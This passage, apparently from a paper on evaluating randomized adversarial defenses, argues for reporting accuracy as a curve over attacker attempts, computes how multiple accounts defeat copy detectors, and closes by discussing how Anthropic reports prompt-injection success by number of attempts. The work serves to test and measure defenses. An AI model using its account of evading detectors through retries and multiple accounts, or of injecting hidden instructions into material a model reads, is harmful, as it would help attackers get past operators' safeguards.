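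Loosening the detector to catch shifted copies causes false alarms. Many customers may send the same company logo, and a fixed camera produces thousands of nearly identical frames. Refusing all of these inputs makes the system less useful for honest users.

A detector that catches only some of the copies leaves the attacker a random number of attempts. Suppose it bans the attacker after each failed attempt with probability d. The chance of success before a ban is

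(1 − p)/((1 − p) + pd).

For p = 0.9 and d = 0.5, an attacker with one account has an 18% chance of success, about the same as with two guaranteed attempts. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 87%. Even with a detector at d = 0.9, it is 69% with ten accounts.

If the system returns its stored answer when it recognises a copy, retrying gains the attacker nothing and expected accuracy is the fitting score, but the system will also repeat a wrong first answer. An operator who relies on any of these measures should have testers try to evade them, and set k to the number of attempts that get through.

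### Accuracy as a curve over the number of attempts

If attackers can query a system repeatedly and need only one success, evaluators should plot k-attempt accuracy against the number of attempts, k. A curve is useful here because operators seldom know k exactly, and it varies among operators of the same classifier. The point at k = 1 is expected accuracy, which readers can compare with results from papers that report only an average.

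If a system locks users out after a fixed number of attempts, its operator can read the curve at that number. An operator who knows what each attempt costs can convert k into an attacker's budget. At 2 dollars per attempt, for example, k = 10 corresponds to a budget of 20 dollars. The curve also shows where the ranking of two classifiers reverses, as it did for DiffPure and GDMP between one and ten draws under the standard PGD attack.

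The evaluator should compute the curve on the system as deployed. If the system votes, each complete vote counts as one attempt. If it reuses random numbers within a session, the test should group attempts into sessions in the same way. If it abstains, the evaluator should count abstentions according to what the deployed system does with those inputs. The curve for a deterministic system is a horizontal line.

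All points on the curve should come from the same finished images. Kassis and colleagues report that DiffPure's any-failure score rises from 17.19% with ten draws to 17.58% with 128, a difference of one image out of 256, although they describe the score as declining consistently with the number of draws. More draws on the same images could not have raised the expected score, but the attack changed along with the number of draws, so these scores do not form a curve over k.

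Some AI developers already report the success of prompt injection against language models by number of attempts. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on its testing, breaks down attack success by number of attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for a later model at one attempt and within 15. For browser use, however, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each test environment but reported the share of all attacks that succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. If every environment received all 100 attacks, a rate of 1.4% could mean that the attacker succeeded at least once in a single environment or in all of them.
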